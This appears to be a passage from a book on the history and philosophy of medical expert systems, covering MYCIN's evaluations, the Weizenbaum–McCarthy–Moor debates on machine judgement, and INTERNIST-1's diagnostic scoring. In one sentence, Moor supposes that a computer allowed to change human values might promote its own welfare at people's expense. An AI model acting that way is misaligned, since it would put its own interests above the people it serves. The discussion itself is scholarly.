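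But MYCIN could not justify the rules themselves. Its specialists had left out many of the steps that connected a finding with a conclusion, since the program didn't need them to give good advice. A rule might rest on a known cause, as with streptomycin and deafness, or only on a statistical pattern, as with crowded housing and outbreaks of meningococcal meningitis. MYCIN handled both the same way. Some rules came with a sentence of justification and a journal reference, which the program could print but not reason about. A doctor who doubted a rule and lacked the knowledge to check it still had to trust the specialist who wrote it. Philosophers call it epistemic dependence when someone has good reason to believe something because an expert does, but can't check it themselves.

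MYCIN's builders had it explain its advice partly so that people would accept it, but a plausible explanation may also make a doctor more willing to follow the program when it is wrong. The builders acknowledged that only controlled studies in a clinic could show whether explanations made a difference, and they never ran such studies with MYCIN.

### Three evaluations

Meehl could compare predictions with what happened afterwards. *The Problem of Evaluation* explains why MYCIN's builders thought this would be a poor way to test a prescription. A patient with a serious infection may die despite the best available treatment or recover despite the wrong antibiotic. The laboratory may eventually grow a rare organism that no specialist would have suspected from the early evidence. So the builders counted MYCIN as correct if it agreed with the experts, even if both turned out to be wrong.

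In the first study, which Shortliffe reported in 1974, five infectious disease doctors at Stanford reviewed MYCIN's advice on 15 patients with blood infections. Its approval rating was just under 75 per cent. The reviewers complained that they couldn't get a feel for the patients from a printout of questions and answers. They also knew they were judging a computer, which may have made them stricter.

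For the second study, in the mid-1970s, the builders recruited ten experts, half of them from outside Stanford, and gave them the patients' charts instead of printouts. MYCIN's rules had improved considerably by then, but the approval rating was again about 75 per cent. These experts also knew that the advice came from a computer. One doubted that it had an adequate sense of how sick the patient was: "You'd have to see a patient like this in order to judge."

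The builders were discouraged because they had wanted 90 per cent before they would let doctors use MYCIN on patients. But neither study had measured how often experts would approve of one another's prescriptions. Without that figure, nobody could say whether 75 per cent was poor or close to the best anyone could get.

Yu, Fagan and colleagues (1979) dealt with both problems in *An Evaluation of MYCIN's Advice*. A physician who did not know MYCIN's methods or its rules for meningitis picked ten difficult cases from a county hospital, with at least one each of viral, tuberculous, fungal and bacterial meningitis. The researchers ran a written summary of each case through MYCIN. They gave the same summaries to five Stanford specialists in infectious disease, a fellow training in that specialty, a resident (a junior hospital doctor) and a medical student. All eight could consult any book and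 take as long as they liked. The treatment each patient's own doctors had given was the ninth human entry.

Eight specialists from other institutions, all of whom had published on meningitis, then evaluated the prescriptions. For each case, they wrote their own prescription and rated each of the ten they were given as equivalent to theirs, an acceptable alternative or unacceptable. The prescriptions came in random order and a standard format, and the evaluators did not know that a computer had produced any of them. With eight evaluators and ten cases, each prescriber received 80 ratings.

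| Prescriber | Ratings of equivalent or acceptable | Cases in which most evaluators approved (of 10) | Cases in which the drugs missed a treatable organism |
|---|---|---|---|
| MYCIN | 65% | 7 | 0 |
| Specialist 1 | 62.5% | 5 | 1 |
| Specialist 2 | 60% | 5 | 1 |
| Fellow | 60% | 5 | 1 |
| Specialist 3 | 57.5% | 4 | 0 |
| Patient's own doctors | 57.5% | 7 | 0 |
| Specialist 4 | 55% | 5 | 0 |
| Resident | 45% | 3 | 1 |
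| Specialist 5 | 42.5% | 3 | 0 |
| Student | 30% | 1 | 3 |

MYCIN scored highest, but only two ratings out of 80 separated it from the best of the Stanford specialists. With ten cases, that lead is no evidence that MYCIN was better. The results are still fair evidence that it prescribed about as well as the specialists, because the test separated strong prescribers from weak ones. The student came last, and the differences across the whole group were larger than chance would easily explain.

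MYCIN's thoroughness probably helped. Five of the seven prescriptions that missed a treatable organism were for one patient with tuberculous meningitis. Yu and colleagues mention a week of headaches and other symptoms before admission as a subtle clue to that disease. MYCIN always checked for this clue, which a tired doctor may overlook.

In three cases MYCIN's choice failed to win approval from a majority of the evaluators, and each time it had prescribed penicillin alone. In one of these, a case of meningococcal meningitis, four evaluators had also prescribed only penicillin, while the other four wanted a second drug until the laboratory had identified the organism. The patients' own doctors had been more cautious still. They gave two or three drugs in eight of the ten cases, and in six of those eight, one drug or none would have been enough. Extra drugs protect against an organism that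 nobody has thought of, but they can have toxic effects and lead to further infections. Two specialists could agree about every probability in such a case and still disagree about whether the protection justifies those risks.

A later analysis of the same data found that two evaluators chosen at random would disagree about whether a prescription was acceptable 4 times out of 10, so the 65 per cent doesn't mean that MYCIN was wrong about a third of the time. The analysis also used the evaluators' ratings to score their own prescriptions. The evaluators averaged about 70 per cent, and half of them did better than MYCIN. This comparison is rough, because nine of their 80 prescriptions matched nothing that their colleagues had rated. Still, the usual summary of the original study, that MYCIN outscored the human experts, is true only of the experts at Stanford.

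The study also left out a large part of a doctor's work, because someone else had already gathered the information and written it down, as in most of the comparisons that followed Meehl. No doctor treated a patient with MYCIN's help, so the results can't show whether a doctor who consulted MYCIN would do better than one who didn't. The results were still impressive enough for the philosopher James Moor to use MYCIN in an argument about which decisions people should leave to computers.

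### What doctors said they wanted

*An Analysis of Physicians' Attitudes* (Teach and Shortliffe, 1981) reports a survey of 146 doctors about programs of this kind. Eighty-five had signed up for a Stanford course on computers in medicine. The other 61 taught at Stanford's medical school or practised nearby, and were the 41 per cent who answered a mailed questionnaire.

The doctors rated 15 possible demands on a scale from −2 (unimportant) to +2 (important). They rated the program's ability to explain its advice highest, at 1.42, followed by being able to reach it at any time and place (1.14) and its ability to show an understanding of its own medical knowledge (0.99). They gave perfection low ratings, with −0.25 for never making an error in planning treatment and −0.45 for never making a wrong diagnosis. They were most opposed to such a program becoming the standard for acceptable medical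 practice (−0.80). These views hardly varied between academics and private practitioners, or between doctors who had used computers and those who hadn't.

The survey doesn't quite establish Teach and Shortliffe's conclusion that doctors would reject a program that gave its advice dogmatically, even if it was impressively accurate. None of the 15 demands was for a program to be as accurate as a specialist, so the doctors never had to weigh explanation against ordinary accuracy. Doctors who didn't insist on perfection may still have cared about accuracy more than anything else. The survey also recorded what doctors said about programs that most of them had never used, and more than half the sample had been interested enough to sign up for a course.

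It does support the builders' decision to model MYCIN on a consultant, because the doctors were more willing to accept programs that helped with their work than programs that took over tasks they normally did themselves.

### Why no ward used it

No hospital used MYCIN routinely to treat patients. Its builders had intended to try it on the wards, but they decided not to, because they expected doctors to reject it for the mundane reasons they describe in *Human Engineering of Medical Expert Systems*. Their prediction is easy to believe, but nobody tested it.

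Most doctors were satisfied with the way they chose antibiotics, despite considerable evidence that doctors often chose badly. Any who did want advice could more easily have phoned a specialist. To use MYCIN, they would have had to find a free terminal, log on and answer 50 or 60 questions, typing in laboratory results that other computers at Stanford already held. They couldn't enter an important fact until the program asked for it. When the shared computer was busy, a consultation might take between half an hour and an hour. For a patient with suspected meningitis, that could use up the whole hour that NICE now allows for starting antibiotics.

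These were good reasons not to consult MYCIN, but a doctor who did get through all the questions would have had as much reason to follow its advice as if the consultation had taken ten seconds. The builders admitted they had been naive to think that a demonstrated need and an accurate program would be enough.

MYCIN's developers designed their next program, ONCOCIN, to fit the routine of a cancer clinic. Doctors there already filled in a form after examining each patient on chemotherapy. From May 1981, some of them filled it in on a screen instead, which took five to seven minutes. The program had usually worked out a treatment plan by the time they finished. Getting this advice took almost no extra effort, though that gave the doctors no more reason to believe it. They could accept the plan or change it.

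MYCIN's other problem, that its rules went out of date, did affect whether a doctor should believe it. The builders stopped updating the rules in 1978, when two of its medical specialists were leaving Stanford and money for extending its knowledge was hard to find. Over the next five years, a new group of antibiotics, the third-generation cephalosporins, changed the treatment of many infections. MYCIN's rules did not mention ceftriaxone or cefotaxime, two drugs in this group that WHO now recommends for suspected bacterial meningitis. A doctor who consulted MYCIN in 1983 could have pointed to a published, blinded test in which it had matched specialists, and she could have typed WHY after every question and received an accurate account of the rule behind it. But those answers would not have told her that better drugs had become available since the specialists wrote the rules.

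## Whether judgement can be given to a computer, 1976 to 1990

In 1976, while MYCIN's builders were trying to show that a program could prescribe as well as a specialist, Joseph Weizenbaum published *Computer Power and Human Reason*. Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), argued that people should refuse to let a computer make some decisions, such as those in a courtroom or a psychiatrist's office, even if it might reach the right verdict.

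In the 1960s Weizenbaum had written ELIZA, a simple program that imitated a psychotherapist, largely by turning the user's sentences into questions. According to a review by the Stanford geneticist Lederberg (1976), he wrote the book because people had responded to ELIZA as if it were a sympathetic companion.

### Weizenbaum's argument

Some readers took Weizenbaum to mean that computers could never be clever enough. He denied it. In *A Response to John McCarthy* (1976), he repeated the book's statement that he could see "no way to put a bound" on the intelligence a computer might in principle attain. His argument concerned where a computer's knowledge comes from, and it goes roughly like this:

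1. People understand human affairs largely because they have lived among other people and faced human problems.
2. A computer, however intelligent, must acquire its knowledge of the world differently.
3. Its intelligence will therefore always be alien to human intelligence over a certain range of human affairs.
4. Within that range, an alien intelligence can reach verdicts only on bases that people should not accept.
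5. So people should not give a computer such decisions, even if its verdicts are sometimes correct.

The physicist Daniel Greenberger defended the book in *Book-review complaint*, a letter to *Physics Today* (Greenberger, 1977). He quoted the idea behind the opening steps of the argument, that the problems an organism faces largely define it and that people face problems no machine could face. A judge, for example, was once a child, has probably lied to someone, and knows how it feels to dread punishment. A computer could store descriptions of these experiences without having had any of them.

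Weizenbaum's claim about unacceptable bases means that accuracy is not enough to settle some matters, because people also have a stake in how a verdict is reached. Bishop and Trout would tell a doctor to follow the method with the best record, even if she cannot understand how it works.

Weizenbaum was less clear about which matters these were. His response to McCarthy mentions "a certain range of human affairs", but a passage in the book describes computer intelligence as alien to all authentic human concerns. Surviving meningitis is surely an authentic human concern, so the wider claim would rule out MYCIN as well as the computer judge. The historian Philipp Sarasin (2022), rereading the book more than 40 years later, found it sweeping and contradictory, and this inconsistency is a fair example. The narrower claim is easier to defend and better fits Weizenbaum's examples of judges and psychiatrists.

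Weizenbaum also had an argument about the effect computers would have on people. He held that treating someone as less than a whole person dehumanises them. A surgeon has to see the patient as an object while cutting, but should keep the whole person somewhere in mind, and nobody should lead the patient to see himself as a mere object. Weizenbaum feared that psychotherapy by computer would necessarily lead patients to see themselves that way. This is a prediction about patients, which researchers could at least partly test by asking them, and it doesn't depend on the claim that computers are alien.

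### Replies from computer scientists

John McCarthy, who ran Stanford's artificial intelligence laboratory, was Weizenbaum's fiercest critic. Weizenbaum had attributed to McCarthy the question of what a judge knows that we cannot tell a computer, and said that even asking it was an obscenity. Much of their exchange was about the Defense Department and academic politics, but they also disagreed about whether different experience makes understanding impossible. In *Reply to Weizenbaum's Reply and Challenge to a Debate*, McCarthy (1976) pointed out that people who are deaf and blind develop views of the world surprisingly similar to everyone else's.

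The example shows that a person can lack a great deal of ordinary experience and still understand other people. But a deaf-blind child gets hungry, has a family and will one day die, so she shares far more with a judge than any computer does. Language models make the question harder than it was in 1976, when Weizenbaum could reasonably assume that a program contained little information about human life beyond what a programmer had typed in. The models have had no childhood, but their makers train them on an enormous amount of writing by people about their own. Someone can still object that reading about an experience such as grief is different from having it.

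The two men also argued about the word "cure". McCarthy couldn't see what would be wrong with a computer therapist that cured people. Weizenbaum answered that prefrontal lobotomy, an operation that cuts connections in the front of the brain, also "cures" some disorders. McCarthy replied that lobotomy doesn't cure people if it destroys essential parts of their personality. McCarthy was more convincing here, since any sensible test of a therapy would count such damage as harm. Their practical positions were closer than their tone suggests, because McCarthy knew of no program he would support as a therapist and thought work on one premature until scientists understood the mind better.

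Benjamin Kuipers, a researcher at MIT's artificial intelligence laboratory, tried to restate the book's good points more calmly. In *Some thoughts on Joe Weizenbaum's book*, Kuipers (1976) expected an enormous cultural gulf between people and any intelligent computer. Psychiatrists and judges have to share a good deal of culture with the people they deal with, so he thought a computer would be unsuitable for either job. He called this a technical judgement, not a moral one. This concedes less to Weizenbaum than it seems to, because the objection would no longer hold if somebody built a computer that didn't misread people, and Weizenbaum wanted an objection that would hold even then.

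Lederberg dismissed much of the book as repeated assertions of personal faith, but was persuaded by one point, that compassion and judgement draw on knowledge that takes a lifetime of being human to acquire. He also expected programs to become too complex for anyone to write out in detail. He wrote that the designers' intelligence would be no reason to trust such a program. It would be another experiment, "to be validated only by experience", which is how people have to treat learned systems.

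Bruce Buchanan, one of MYCIN's builders, wrote the reply that bears most directly on advisory systems, *Review of Joseph Weizenbaum's Computer Power and Human Reason* (Buchanan, 1976). He doubted that the rule against treating people as less than whole persons was easy to apply, since elections, for instance, treat voters as anonymous and are better for it. He also warned that Weizenbaum's view, taken to an extreme, would rank the worst human decision-maker above the best possible program.

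Buchanan thought programs were most dangerous in the hands of poor managers. A competent manager understands the basis for a program's decisions, and is able and willing to override it. A program becomes less dangerous in anyone's hands if the user can follow its reasoning from problem to solution and question its assumptions. He wanted researchers to work out how a program could give a manager enough information to accept responsibility for its output, and how it could convey the limits of its knowledge.

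In a message to Buchanan that September, Weizenbaum (1976) said the review was deep enough to deserve a carefully considered and written reply, but that he would not find the time. He did answer McCarthy, who had made him angry, but never wrote Buchanan such a reply.

Buchanan's standard suits a program like MYCIN, whose user could ask for the rule behind each question. Even a competent manager can't understand the basis for an opaque system's decisions, so by this standard he presumably shouldn't use one, however good its record. Being willing to override a system isn't always good either, because an expert who overrides an accurate formula has to be very good at picking the cases in which it is wrong, as the earlier arithmetic showed.

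Ten years later, McCarthy (1986) returned to the subject in *Reply to Weizenbaum* and set no limit on how well a program might eventually understand people. It might learn about them by scientific experiment and come to know more about humans than humans do, just as humans know more about dogs and viruses than dogs and viruses know about themselves. The comparison supports his case about knowledge but not about verdicts. A scientist can know everything about a virus without sharing any of its problems, and Weizenbaum did not want a judge to be in roughly that position.

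McCarthy was also not worried that people would trust expert systems too much. He hadn't heard of anyone doing so, and expected any such error to be "rudely corrected". Some errors are corrected, but a program that wrongly advised a university to reject a good applicant would not be, because nobody sees how the rejected applicant would have done. Bishop and Trout made the same point about human interviewers.

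### Moor's empirical answer

James Moor, a philosopher at Dartmouth College, thought that both sides were making confident claims about matters that needed evidence. In *Are There Decisions Computers Should Never Make?*, Moor (1979) first asked whether computers make decisions at all. In a narrow sense, deciding means selecting a course of action, which people can do by tossing a coin. In a broad sense, it also includes finding and weighing the options.

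Moor argued that computers can do this too, and his example was Arthur Samuel's draughts program. The program looked a few moves ahead and scored each position it might reach by adding up weighted features of the board. By playing many games, sometimes against itself, it learned which features mattered and changed their weights. It played badly at first but improved until it beat a human champion. Moor didn't think the program's lack of consciousness mattered, because people also make decisions without being aware of them, as when they drive through heavy traffic while thinking about something else.

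Moor distinguished the ability to make decisions from the power to make them. Many Americans may be able to make presidential decisions, but only one at a time has the authority. He argued that the claim that only people decide, and use computers to do it, confuses the two. Voters use a president to make decisions, but the president still makes them. In these terms, MYCIN had some ability to choose antibiotics but no power to prescribe them. Turning an advisory system into a decider gives it that power without changing its ability.

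Moor held that how well a computer can perform any intellectual task is an empirical matter. Logicians have proved that no computer can determine, for every possible program, whether it will eventually stop. But people seem to be no better off, so the proof is no argument for reserving decisions for humans. Moor was just as sceptical of the 1958 prediction by the researchers Herbert Simon and Allen Newell that machines would handle the full range of human problems within "the visible future". The evidence he had was patchy. DENDRAL, a Stanford program that worked out the structure of molecules from laboratory data, rivalled the best human experts on certain families of molecules but performed at novice level or worse in most of chemistry.

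Moor said that a computer's competence can be judged by its record of past decisions and by the justifications it can offer, and that the importance of each depends on how clear the standards are. The standards for picking winning horses are clear, because a horse either wins a race or doesn't. Someone who regularly picks winners doesn't need to explain how, and a good explanation can't make up for regularly picking losers. The standards for a professor's grades are fuzzy. Nobody can count how many of the grades were correct, but a colleague can read the reasons for each one.

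Experts disagree about some antibiotic prescriptions, so Moor noted that MYCIN's early approval rating of 75 per cent was an imperfect guide to its competence, but that a doctor could also check the reasons for its advice. Looking inside the program can also help, but Moor considered this inessential because we call other people competent without inspecting their brains.

His account of justifications suits MYCIN better than a language model, whose stated reasons may have played no part in its verdict. This may not matter much for the case at hand, since a judge can read the legal precedents a system cites and decide whether they support the sentence. It matters a great deal for later cases, because a good justification is evidence of lasting competence only if the same reasoning will produce the next verdict. If it may not, people have to rely mainly on the system's record, and a clear record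 is hard to get when standards are fuzzy.

Moor thought "the computer says so" should carry no weight unless someone had rigorously tested the computer's competence at the task. In his example, a company announces that a computer has decided to cut staff by 20 per cent. The managers had chosen the size of the cut and the rule for making it, and the computer had only identified the 20 per cent of staff with the least seniority.

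### Informed outsiders

Moor replied to Weizenbaum that an outsider may lack information without lacking competence. A visiting doctor may make better medical decisions than anyone in the community she visits, even though its customs are strange to her. Similarly, a computer that never gets an infection may be very competent at treating infections. Moor also complained that Weizenbaum never explained what he meant by the "bases" of a verdict. If he meant the justifications, a computer might conceivably offer superb ones, including a better theory of justice than any we have. If he meant the computer's internal workings, he hadn't shown why people must always find them unacceptable.

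This is a strong answer to anyone who thinks a computer must be bad at judging people, but a less complete one to Weizenbaum, who allowed that the verdicts might be correct. A verdict that is very likely to be correct can still rest on the wrong sort of basis. Suppose 1,000 people are at a concert and the organisers sold only 20 tickets. Anyone picked at random is 98 per cent likely to have got in without paying, but few people would want a court to convict on that alone. A defendant seems entitled to a verdict based on what he did. The philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen made a similar example well known in 1977.

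The example shows that reliability isn't all that matters in a courtroom, but it supports Weizenbaum only up to a point, because the objection would no longer apply to a computer that examined the evidence about the particular defendant. To keep the computer out, Weizenbaum would have to add that a defendant is entitled to be heard by another human being. Many people believe this, and no improvement in the computer's performance would give them a reason to stop. But it is a claim about who has the standing to judge, and it needs its own defence. Weizenbaum can't defend it by saying that computers are alien, because a foreign judge who badly misunderstood the defendant would still be a human being.

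The argument is also weak on a hospital ward. The man with suspected meningitis wants the drug that will save him. He may also want a person to talk to him and take responsibility, but he has no obvious complaint if a program that has never been ill made the best choice of antibiotic.

### Three dubious maxims

Even if computers became competent to make many important decisions, people might want to forbid them from making some. Moor considered three general rules for doing this, which he called "dubious maxims" because each sounds reasonable but has exceptions.

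- **Computers should never make decisions that people want to make.** People enjoy running their own lives, and a computer that decided which shoe to put on first would be an intrusion, however well it chose. But some people also want to make medical decisions. If a computer made these so much better that it saved many lives, Moor thought there would be a powerful moral case for letting it.
- **Computers should never make decisions that people can make more competently.** This sounds right for matters of life and death. But some factory work and long space flights are so dull or dangerous that sparing people the job may be worth some loss of competence.
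- **Computers should never make decisions that people cannot override.** Moor imagined that computers drive cars and cause far fewer deaths than human drivers, but that accidents soar whenever people override them. There would then be a strong case for making it practically impossible to override them.

The driving example conflicts directly with Buchanan's account of the competent manager. Moor knew that it depends on an invented fact, that people make things worse when they override the computer. His point was that someone has to find out whether this is true. The answer may differ between kinds of decision, and even between groups of users.

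Moor's test was whether using a computer for a given decision would better serve people's values and goals. He therefore set one firm limit, that computers should never decide our basic goals and values or the priorities among them. These include human life and happiness, the reduction of suffering, and the search for truth. Because they are basic, we have no further goals by which to judge a change to them. A computer that changed them might start to promote its own welfare at the expense of ours.

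He didn't expect this to restrict computers much, since people rarely change their basic values. The philosopher Deborah Johnson objected in 2025 that values are already intertwined with the decisions computers make. If so, people can't keep values for themselves just by withholding one class of decision from computers.

A parole program might estimate that a prisoner has a 30 per cent chance of committing another crime. If releasing someone who reoffends is twice as bad as holding someone who would not have, the board should hold prisoners whose risk is above one in three, and so release this one. If it is four times as bad, the threshold falls to one in five and the board should hold him. A program that reports only "hold" already includes a choice about how to weigh public safety against a prisoner's freedom. MYCIN's certainty factors similarly combined the likelihood of an organism with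 the danger of leaving it untreated.

Moor could answer that he had reserved priorities, as well as values, for people to decide. But then his restriction covers far more than he supposed, since almost any recommendation to act involves such a trade-off. If it covers only general values such as life, happiness and truth, the parole program can still decide what matters most to the prisoner.

A partial remedy is to have the program report the 30 per cent and let the board set the threshold. This works when somebody can separate the probability from the harms. That is much harder with a program that has learned from thousands of past parole decisions, because its output reflects whatever trade-offs earlier boards made, and it may not be able to report them. Written rules are better in this respect, since a critic could at least read MYCIN's rules and ask the specialists why they had chosen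 a number.

### Skill that experts can't state

Other arguments concerned skill rather than values and standing, and were aimed at programs like MYCIN. Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher at Berkeley, had argued in 1972 that all intelligent behaviour involves capacities nobody can program. Moor agreed that people usually grasp a whole situation at once and pick out what matters, and that the computers of 1979 were far worse at it. But he replied that behaviour that seems to follow no laws at one level may follow them at another, so the skill might still be computable.

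Hubert Dreyfus and his brother Stuart, an expert in operations research, gave a more detailed argument in *Mind over Machine* (1986). They described how adults acquire a skill in five stages, with driving as one of their examples:

1. A **novice** follows rules that ignore the situation, such as changing gear at a certain speed.
2. An **advanced beginner** also uses cues learned from experience, such as the sound of the engine.
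3. A **competent** driver chooses a goal, works out a plan, and feels responsible for how it turns out.
4. A **proficient** driver sees at once that she is taking a wet bend too fast, but then thinks about whether to brake.
5. An **expert** slows down without having to think about it.

On this account, rules belong mostly to the early stages. When the builders of an expert system press a specialist for rules, he goes back to rules like those he learned as a beginner and no longer uses. A program built from such rules may become competent, but the brothers predicted that it would not consistently do as well as the experts who supplied the rules in areas where people have real intuitive expertise.

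The brothers cited an experiment in which the chess master Julio Kaplan had to add up numbers read out at about one a second while playing at five seconds a move. He still more than held his own against a slightly weaker master, so he can hardly have been working through rules consciously. In another study they cited, people watched films of six people giving CPR, only one of whom was an experienced paramedic. Working paramedics picked out the expert about 90 per cent of the time. Instructors did so only 30 per cent of the time, and the brothers thought this was because they looked for someone who followed the textbook rules. Because the films showed only one expert, the result is suggestive at best.

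Neither study shows that a program must do worse than an expert. Even if experts don't use rules, a program that does may still beat them. In 1997 IBM's Deep Blue defeated the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, by examining around 200 million positions a second, far more than a person could. MYCIN's success against the Stanford specialists doesn't settle the question either. Everyone in that study worked from written summaries, so a specialist who could tell at a glance how ill a patient was couldn't use that skill.

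The case of Goldberg's psychologists also raises a doubt about intuition itself. They believed they were reading a pattern in the personality scores, but a sum of five scores was much more accurate. The Dreyfuses' best defence is that drivers and chess players learn quickly from their mistakes, while a psychologist may never discover that a diagnosis was wrong. Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein similarly concluded in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009) that intuition deserves trust only where events are regular enough to learn from and people get long practice with good feedback. So a doctor can't tell from her sense of seeing a case whole whether her intuition is reliable.

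The argument from unwritten skill is that nobody can get an expert's skill into a program by asking for rules. It is much weaker against learned systems, which don't need those rules. A learning program adjusts itself over many examples, which is close to how the Dreyfuses thought an expert learns. Samuel's draughts program already did something similar when it revised its own weights, though Samuel had chosen the features.

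The brothers recognised this possibility. In a 1988 article, *Making a Mind versus Modeling the Brain*, they judged neural networks, the learning systems from which language models descend, much more favourably than rule-based programs. They still worried about new cases. Many generalisations fit any set of examples, and a network might learn one that no person would. To generalise as people do, they suggested, it might need a human body and human needs. This is close to Weizenbaum's claim that a computer's intelligence must be alien, but it is easier to test because it predicts strange mistakes. A doctor can look for those mistakes in the system's record, so long as the record includes patients unlike the ones it learned from.

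### What the user supplies

Harry Collins, a sociologist of science, asked where the skill is when an expert system works. In the early 1970s he had studied scientists trying to build a new kind of laser, and found that nobody succeeded by using published instructions alone. The scientists who succeeded had all been in contact with someone who had already built one. In *Artificial Experts* (1990) he argued that a computer appears skilled partly because the people around it supply what it lacks, usually without noticing.

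A pocket calculator was one of his examples. If a man is 69 inches tall, multiplying by 2.54 gives his height as 175.26 centimetres. The arithmetic is correct, but a man who gave that as his height would sound odd, because nobody's height is fixed to a tenth of a millimetre. The user rounds the figure to 175 and credits the calculator with the answer.

MYCIN's users did much of this work. To answer the program's question about whether a patient had serious burns, someone had to look at the burns and judge their severity. Someone had to look through a microscope and choose between 0.6 and 0.8 to express their uncertainty. At the end of the consultation, a doctor had to notice if the recommendation made no sense for the patient. Einhorn's pathologists, who were good at reading biopsies but bad at combining what they saw, had supplied the same kind of skill to a regression model.

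The results of testing an expert system therefore depend partly on who enters the findings. A program that does well when specialists enter them may do badly when a medical student does, even though the software is the same. This also complicates deference, because two doctors can follow the same program faithfully and reach different prescriptions if they answered its questions differently. A doctor who entered "serious" in answer to one of those questions may have settled the matter herself, even if she says she only followed the computer's advice.

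Collins's argument also applies to learned systems, though more strongly to some than to others. A program that reads X-ray images directly doesn't need anyone to describe them. Language models go further, since they can cope with spelling mistakes, vague questions and half-finished case notes, and can put their answers in terms the user understands. Collins thought this kind of fluency depended on taking part in human society, but language models acquired it by training on text, which counts against the strong form of his view.

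Users still have to know enough to doubt a language model when it invents a fact. The better the model is at the rest of the conversation, the less practice they get at doubting it. A user can see that the calculator's answer of 175.26 needs rounding, but a non-specialist has no similar sign that a fluent paragraph about antibiotics is wrong.

### Reckoning and judgement

Brian Cantwell Smith, a philosopher and computer scientist, restated the case against machine judgement in *The Promise of Artificial Intelligence* (2019), after learned systems had begun to do what the Dreyfuses said written rules could not. He called what existing systems do "reckoning", which includes calculation and pattern recognition, and accepted that machines might do it far better than people. He reserved "judgment" for deliberation "grounded in ethical commitment and responsible action" and suited to the situation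 in which someone has to act.

For Smith, judgement requires knowing the difference between the world and one's description of it, and caring whether the description is right. If a clerk has typed a patient's age as 27, a doctor who sees a man in his seventies rejects the number, because she is trying to treat the man and the record is only a means to that. A program that has only the record can calculate correctly from 27 without detecting the error.

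Part of Smith's argument concerns performance, which engineers can work on. They could give the program a camera, or have it flag ages that don't fit the rest of the notes. A language model might well flag a 27-year-old's long history of old-age complaints. Each improvement weakens the claim that systems which only reckon will fail in unusual cases. Smith argued that existing approaches weren't leading to judgement, but he did not claim to prove that no machine could ever have it.

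The claim about caring is different, because a perfect record would not refute it. A system might prescribe correctly for every patient and still have nothing at stake in whether any of them lived. It is less clear why this should stop a doctor from following its advice, since doctors rightly rely on thermometers, which don't care about patients either. Smith's distinction is a better reason to keep a committed person in charge of the decision than for that person to prefer her own diagnosis. If the program is right more often than she is, her concern for the patient is a reason to take its advice seriously.

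Smith feared that people would use reckoning systems where the situation calls for judgement, and that reckoning would impress them so much that they would come to expect nothing more of one another. The second fear is close to Weizenbaum's worry that a patient treated by a computer would learn to see himself as an object. Both are predictions about how people will change, and a comparison of prescriptions like the one that made MYCIN well known can't test either.

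## INTERNIST-1 and the dispute over who makes the diagnosis, 1982 to 1994

MYCIN advised on blood infections and meningitis, so a doctor who consulted it had already decided roughly what was wrong. But doctors often don't know even that much. In the early 1970s the physician Jack Myers and the computer scientist Harry Pople, both at the University of Pittsburgh, set out to build a program that could diagnose almost any disease in internal medicine, the branch that covers most adult illness outside surgery. They called it INTERNIST-1. Randolph Miller, a medical student, joined them in 1973 and later became a leading defender of the view that such programs should assist doctors, not replace them.

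Myers was the doctor other good doctors turned to with their hardest cases. Miller (2010), in *A History of the INTERNIST-1 and Quick Medical Reference (QMR) Computer-Assisted Diagnosis*, says he had a photographic memory and spent 20 hours a week in the library. Even so, a symptom or test result could go into the program's description of a disease only if two separate groups had reported it in patients they had seen themselves. By 1982 the team had spent 15 person-years on the knowledge base, which described over 500 diseases and about 3,550 findings. Miller, Pople and Myers (1982), in *INTERNIST-1, An Experimental Computer-Based Diagnostic Consultant for General Internal Medicine*, estimated that it covered roughly 70 to 75 per cent of the major diagnoses in internal medicine.

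### How the program compared diseases

Each disease had a profile listing the findings that can occur with it. Every finding in a profile had two ratings, one for how strongly it suggests the disease and one for how often patients with the disease have it. In the profile for alcoholic hepatitis, an inflammation of the liver caused by drinking, fever scored 4 out of 5 for frequency but 0 for how strongly it suggests the disease, because so many other illnesses cause fever. Each finding also had a third rating, which stayed the same from one disease to another, for how important it was to explain the finding.

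The program turned these ratings into points:

| Rating | Finding present, and the disease explains it (by strength of suggestion) | Finding absent, though the disease often causes it (by frequency) | Finding present, but the disease doesn't explain it (by importance) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | +1 | – | – |
| 1 | +4 | −1 | −2 |
| 2 | +10 | −4 | −6 |
| 3 | +20 | −7 | −10 |
| 4 | +40 | −15 | −20 |
| 5 | +80 | −30 | −40 |

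Suppose a man has a history of alcoholism, a tender upper right abdomen, jaundice and a fever. The program gives these findings 10, 10, 4 and 1 points for alcoholic hepatitis, or 25 in all. Most patients with the disease lose their appetite, but he hasn't, so the program subtracts 15. He also has a cough, which isn't in the disease's profile. If a cough rates 3 for importance, the program subtracts another 10, and his total is 0.

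INTERNIST-1 settled on the leading disease once it scored at least 90 points more than its nearest competitor. Only the gap between scores mattered, so a disease with a total of 0 could still be chosen. The program's makers chose 90 because it is slightly more than the 80 points given for a finding that occurs in only one disease.

A patient may have several diseases at once, so the program also had to work out which diseases were competitors. It treated two diseases as competitors if together they explained no more of the findings than one of them did alone. If hepatitis would explain a patient's jaundice and swollen liver, and gallstones would explain only the jaundice, the two compete. Arthritis would explain his stiff joints, which hepatitis wouldn't, so he may have both arthritis and hepatitis.

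When no disease scored far enough ahead of the others, the program used the scores to choose what to ask next. If five or more diseases had close scores, it asked about findings that those diseases usually cause, so that a "no" might eliminate some of them. If one disease had a clear but insufficient lead, it asked about findings that would strongly suggest that disease. After reaching a conclusion, which it could not take back, it removed every finding the disease could explain and started again with the remaining findings.

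### Nineteen hard cases

To test INTERNIST-1, Miller and colleagues used a long-running series in the *New England Journal of Medicine*, in which an expert discusses a difficult case from Massachusetts General Hospital before a pathologist gives the answer. They took cases from 1969, which they hadn't used while developing the program, and dropped any that involved a major disease missing from its knowledge base. That left 19 of 42 cases, with 43 major diagnoses between them. The program received only the findings that the expert had.

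| | INTERNIST-1 | Hospital's own doctors | Expert discussants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct and definite | 17 | 23 | 29 |
| Correct but tentative | 8 | 5 | 6 |
| **All correct diagnoses (of 43)** | **25** | **28** | **35** |
| Missed | 18 | 15 | 8 |
| Wrong diagnoses | 11 | 13 | 13 |

The program did nearly as well as the hospital doctors who had treated the patients, and much worse than the discussants. But when it named a disease, it was about as likely to be right as either group. It was right in 25 of 36 diagnoses (69 per cent), the hospital doctors in 28 of 41 (68 per cent) and the discussants in 35 of 48 (73 per cent). The discussants did better mainly because they found more of the diseases.

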